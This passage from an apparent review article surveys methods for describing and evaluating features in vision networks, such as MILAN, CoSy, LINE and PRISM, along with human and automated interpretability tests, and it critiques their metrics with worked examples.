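MILAN, from 2022, was one of the first methods to write free-text descriptions of units in image networks. Its developers trained a captioning network on descriptions written by people. To choose a description for a unit, MILAN uses a weighted form of pointwise mutual information, which is

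log P(description | images that activate the unit) − log P(description)

The second term penalises descriptions that would suit almost any image, so "striped fabric" can beat "an object".

CLIP-Dissect, the word-matching method that Dorszewski and colleagues used on vision transformers, followed in 2023. It needs no descriptions from people. Its vocabulary is much larger than Broden's but is still a fixed list.

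Newer methods use a multimodal language model to describe what the images have in common. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) studied how best to do this for SAE latents in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They had GPT-4.1 write a short description of each latent from some images that activate it and some that don't. To test the description, they asked GPT-4.1 whether the description applied to each of up to 200 new images, half of which activated the latent. They then computed the F1 score of these answers against the latent's actual activity.

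More examples led to better descriptions. Going from one image of each kind to 24 raised F1 from 48.2% to 60.9% for computer-generated faces, and by 4 to 6 points for tissue slides and satellite images. But the images that activate a latent most strongly were often poor examples:

| Images | F1, strongest activations only | F1, best wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated faces | 64.1% | 65.0% |
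| Tissue slides | 63.6% | 69.9% |
| Satellite images | 65.0% | 71.2% |

Meissen and colleagues explain this with the example of a latent for pale staining in tissue. An empty slide has even less stain than pale tissue, so it may activate the latent most, but a model given only empty slides can't identify pale staining as the concept.

The choice of images that don't activate the latent also affects the results. For faces, generated pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, such as the same face with and without glasses, worked best. For tissue and satellite images, randomly chosen non-activating images worked better, probably because it's unclear what a satellite image of open water would look like without the water. Even for faces, the advantage of generated pairs disappeared when another model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the descriptions.

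These F1 scores are hard to judge without a baseline. With equal numbers of active and inactive images, the description "a face" would fit every picture of a face, giving a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. That F1 is about the same as the best average for faces (67.2%). However, the descriptions behind that average had an average precision of 73.4%, compared with 50% for "a face", so they do carry information. Meissen and colleagues also tested directions trained to detect known facial attributes. The attributes' correct names scored 88.2% and the generated descriptions 85.2%, so the method can recover a concept when the direction is accurate.

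### Testing a description on generated images

A dataset may contain few or no images that fit a free-text description. *CoSy* therefore has an image generator make them:

1. Generate a set of images from the description.
2. Run them through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the unit's activations on the two sets.

The comparison uses AUC, here the chance that a generated image activates the unit more than an ordinary one, and the mean activation difference (MAD):

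MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on ordinary images) / standard deviation on ordinary images

The test works well on output units, whose correct names are known. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 in four networks, and random names 0.44 to 0.49. For hidden units, the average AUC depended heavily on the method that wrote the descriptions:

| Network (training images) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
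|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the test, because MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw. Vague descriptions are a problem in themselves, but "white areas" would also score low for a unit that really does respond to white areas.

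The test also can't detect a description that is too narrow. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on any image with a dog or a car and 0 on all others, and that 500 of 10,000 ordinary photographs show a dog and another 500 show a car. The unit has an activation of 1 on every image generated from the description "dog". This is higher than its activation on 9,000 of the ordinary photographs and equal to its activation on the other 1,000, so the AUC is 0.95. The MAD is (1 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 3.0. Both are good scores by CoSy's standards, although the description leaves out half of what the unit detects. The even narrower description "border collie" would get the same scores.

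Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in AUC when they deleted half of a concept's labels. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) note in *LINE* that neither AUC nor MAD passes all of those checks.

### Searching for a better description

LINE, a method from Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses image generation to find descriptions of a unit as well as to test them. It starts with the five ImageNet class names that have the strongest effect on the unit and five random ones. A language model reads the names and their scores and suggests a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts. For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting".

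For 25% of units on average, the language model proposed a description that scored higher than the ImageNet class names. Some of these wins may be luck, because each score is an average over only five pictures. The starting names can also misdirect the search. LINE failed to find a feature for graduation attire, apparently because none of the ImageNet names it started from was related to it.

LINE's average AUC on CoSy was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. But LINE and CoSy used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different one, its CoSy scores fell, although they stayed above those of the other methods. They also tested the descriptions without generated images, by correlating a unit's activations on ordinary photographs with another image-text model's (SigLIP's) scores for how well the description fitted each photograph. LINE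 again ranked first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. Noise in SigLIP's scores must account for some of the weakness of this correlation, and most photographs show nothing related to any one description. Still, an AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that a description explains most of what a unit does.

CoSy scores from different papers aren't comparable either. INVERT's average for ViT-B/16 was 0.89 in the original benchmark and 0.79 in the later one, which used a different sample of units.

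### Several descriptions for one feature

A single description can't cover a unit that responds to both dogs and cars. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each feature five descriptions. They tested PRISM only on language models, so their work provides no evidence about images.

PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. If the descriptions are similar, the feature probably has one meaning, and if they differ, it is probably polysemantic. One unit in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had described as possibly having a single meaning, responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things.

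Kopf and colleagues scored PRISM's descriptions with a version of CoSy that generates text instead of images. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes only one. This comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. The average over all five descriptions is a fairer figure, and it was 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's score. At least one of the five descriptions does usually fit, because the best of five scored 0.65 rather than 0.85 when the researchers gave features descriptions that belonged to other features.

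The same procedure could work for images by clustering the photographs that activate a latent before describing them. It would need a check on the number of clusters, because PRISM always writes five descriptions, even when one would be enough.

### Learning a cluster from ten examples

People can understand a group of images without being able to name what they have in common. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi therefore tested understanding and naming separately, on clusters of ImageNet photographs. Clustering the photographs by their representations in two networks, SeLa and MoCo, gave 3,000 clusters for each network.

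In the first test, a participant saw ten images from a cluster and two new ones, and picked the new image that belonged to the cluster. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the second test, a written description replaced the ten images. Each cluster had 20 questions, and three people answered each one.

They grouped the clusters by purity, which measures how well a cluster matches ImageNet's labels:

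purity = 1 − H / log 1,000

H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster. Purity is 1 if all the images have the same label and 0 if all 1,000 labels are equally common. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the groups, with descriptions written by people:

| Purity | SeLa, ten examples | SeLa, description | MoCo, ten examples | MoCo, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
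| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 84.2% | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 95.3% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

People scored 99.0% on 20 ImageNet classes when they saw examples and 95.6% when they saw only the class name. Some names may have misled them, such as "admiral", which is a butterfly in ImageNet.

Descriptions were usually slightly less useful than examples. The main exception was the least pure group of SeLa clusters, where descriptions did 12 points better. Many of these clusters contain blurry or grainy pictures of unrelated things, and the description "low quality photo" conveys this more clearly than ten pictures do.

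The high scores depend on the second image being easy to rule out, since it came from anywhere else in ImageNet. If a cluster shows border collies on grass and the second image shows a teapot, people only need to notice the dogs. When the second image came from the most similar cluster instead, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. This harder test can be too strict, because with 3,000 clusters for 1,000 classes, some clusters are near duplicates. But some neighbouring clusters differ in ways that people can see. For example, SeLa separated close-up portraits of snow leopards from full-body views, and indoor volleyball from beach volleyball.

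Laina, Fong and Vedaldi also generated descriptions automatically. They captioned every image and chose the caption most similar to the others in its cluster and least similar to those in other clusters. In most groups these descriptions scored within a few points of the human ones, but many weren't specific. The caption "biological species perched on a branch" described 27 different SeLa clusters, so it would help someone tell a bird from an unrelated object but not tell those clusters apart.

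### An automatic substitute for people

In a similar test for single units, participants see the images that activate a unit most and those that activate it least, then decide which of two new images activates it strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this test to compare nine networks, but covered only 767 units because such tests are expensive.

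Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of example images E. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the most and least activating examples, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the new images that do and don't activate the unit, the evidence for the right answer is

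d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the most activating examples and 0.3 to the least activating ones, while q⁻ has a similarity of 0.4 to both. Then d is 0.3, which is positive, so the model picks the right image. A logistic function turns d into a probability, and the average over 20 such questions is the unit's machine interpretability score. Only the steepness of this function was fitted to human answers, using 5% of the units that people had rated.

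The score agreed closely with people. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for the averages of the nine networks and 0.80 for single units. The highest correlation one could expect for single units was about 0.82, because each human score comes from only about 30 answers. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also used the score to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest to understand, then tested those units on 236 new participants. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

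Because the scoring required no human participants, it could cover over 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score per network ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and better classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

But the automatic score can only be as good as the test it imitates, and people can pass that test without understanding the unit. For example, if the least activating images all show corn and one of the two new images shows corn, people can pick the other one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this shortcut helps by replacing the most activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which should be almost useless as examples. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

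In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from these scores and conclude that the transformer is more interpretable, with a gain of roughly 26 points to the ResNet-50's 23. This conclusion depends on using subtraction, because the ResNet-50 had less room to improve on its baseline. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives both networks about 57%. The baselines therefore turn the ResNet-50's small lead into a tie rather than clearly reversing it.

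### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that don't include a second image to rule out. They compared two supervised vision transformers with four foundation models, which are networks trained on very large collections of images for use in many tasks. For each network, they trained a TopK SAE on the patch representations from the last layer, with ten times as many latents as the layer has units.

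To choose comparable latents, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three latents that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction for that photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per network. Participants saw the nine photographs that activated a latent most, heat maps showing where it was active in them, and a synthetic image made to activate it strongly.

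In the first test, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower activation than the one they clicked, and m the share of pixels below the photograph's average activation. The score is

0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.7, a click at p = 0.85 scores 0.75, and a click at p = 0.35 scores 0.25. A click exactly at the average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. Clicking on pixels uniformly at random would instead give an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.40 in this example. A latent that is active in one small spot tends to have a high m, so the score is, if anything, slightly unfair to such latents.

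In the second test, participants described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP measured how well each description fitted the active regions of the nine photographs. An unrelated description would score about 0.19. When several people had described the same latent, a language model measured how similar their descriptions were. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

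| Network | Locating (0–100) | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, mid-sized | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below the supervised network of the same size on locating, fit and agreement. The DINOv2 results are a reason not to rely on people's impressions, because participants were most confident about its latents but were worst at locating them and agreed least about what those latents were.

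The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the heat maps are only estimates of where a latent is active. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heat maps from a different method, the mid-sized supervised network still came first, with 73.8, but DINOv3 and CLIP were less than 2 points behind and now scored higher than the small supervised network. The results for descriptions were more stable. Six other image-text models also ranked the mid-sized supervised network above the four foundation models.

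The choice of images may also have favoured the supervised networks, because all the photographs came from ImageNet and the latents were the ones that mattered most for recognising its categories. The ranking might change on tissue slides or satellite images, as Lowe and colleagues' ranking did when they clustered images very unlike ImageNet's.

### What correlated with interpretability

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's scores and a network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet images, outlining objects or deciding which patches belong to the same object. They conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent.

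Six networks are too few to support this. The correlations with classification and outlining objects were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, but even the strongest, between the fit of descriptions and outlining objects, was not statistically significant. Negative correlations would also fit the result from the 835 networks, where better classifiers had less interpretable units. The study does show that high performance doesn't guarantee interpretable features, since the foundation models were the more accurate classifiers.

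The strongest correlation was with locality, meaning how far a latent's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured this from a heat map x of n pixels:

locality = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Locality is 0 if all pixels are equally active and 1 if only one is active. For a heat map of 100 pixels where the active pixels are equally active and the rest are zero, locality is (10 − 2) / 9 = 0.89 with 4 active pixels and (10 − 8) / 9 = 0.22 with 64.

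Across the six networks, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with how well people located latents, 0.99 with the fit of descriptions and 0.82 with agreement. People can easily point at and name what a latent responds to if it is active only on a dog's ear, but if it is active across half the picture, they have to guess what the active areas have in common. DINOv3's training is designed to encourage features that are specific to each part of the image, and people located its latents much better than DINOv2's.

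Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for the same link in single units and found no meaningful relationship. Both results can be right, because Colin and colleagues used SAE latents instead of units and compared averages for whole networks, which can differ in many ways besides locality. Their tests may also depend more on locality, since people have to point in one of them.

The other property that correlated with interpretability was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations with all three measures were about 0.85 on one dataset of such judgements, but 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant on a second. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, showed no clear relationship. Colin and colleagues tested more than 25 correlations, so one or two would probably look significant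 by chance. The evidence is stronger for locality than for broad similarity. To show whether either property makes features easier to understand, an experiment would have to change that property alone and keep the rest of the training the same.

### Where people and annotations disagree

Annotations and people fail on different kinds of feature. The table shows how three imaginary latents would probably do:

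| The latent responds to | Score against annotations | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Babies, which aren't on the list | Low | High |
| Black-footed ferrets but no other ferrets | High, if experts labelled the images | People say "ferret" |
| Dogs strongly and cars weakly | Lower, if the threshold is low enough to include the cars | High, because all the examples show dogs |

The last case is a problem for most of the tests with people in this section, because participants see only the most activating images. With an annotated dataset, researchers can check every level of activation and find both the images a latent misses and those where it is active for no apparent reason, but only for concepts that someone has labeled.

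Laina, Fong and Vedaldi are among the few to have applied both kinds of measure to the same features. The least pure clusters were also the hardest for people, but the two measures gave different results for clusters of middling purity. In clusters with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, the labels are as mixed as if 16 to 32 classes were equally common, but people still recognised new images from these clusters about 97% of the time. The difference is partly due to the easy second image and partly to the use of one label per image, because a fuller list that included "person" would explain some of what the babies have in common.

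Bau and colleagues also used people and annotations to check Network Dissection, but they tested whether a label fitted a unit's top images, not whether people could understand the unit without a label. Colin and colleagues did not compare their SAE latents with annotated concepts, so the latents that people failed to locate or name may correspond to no particular concept, or to concepts that an expert would recognise but most people can't pick out from nine photographs.
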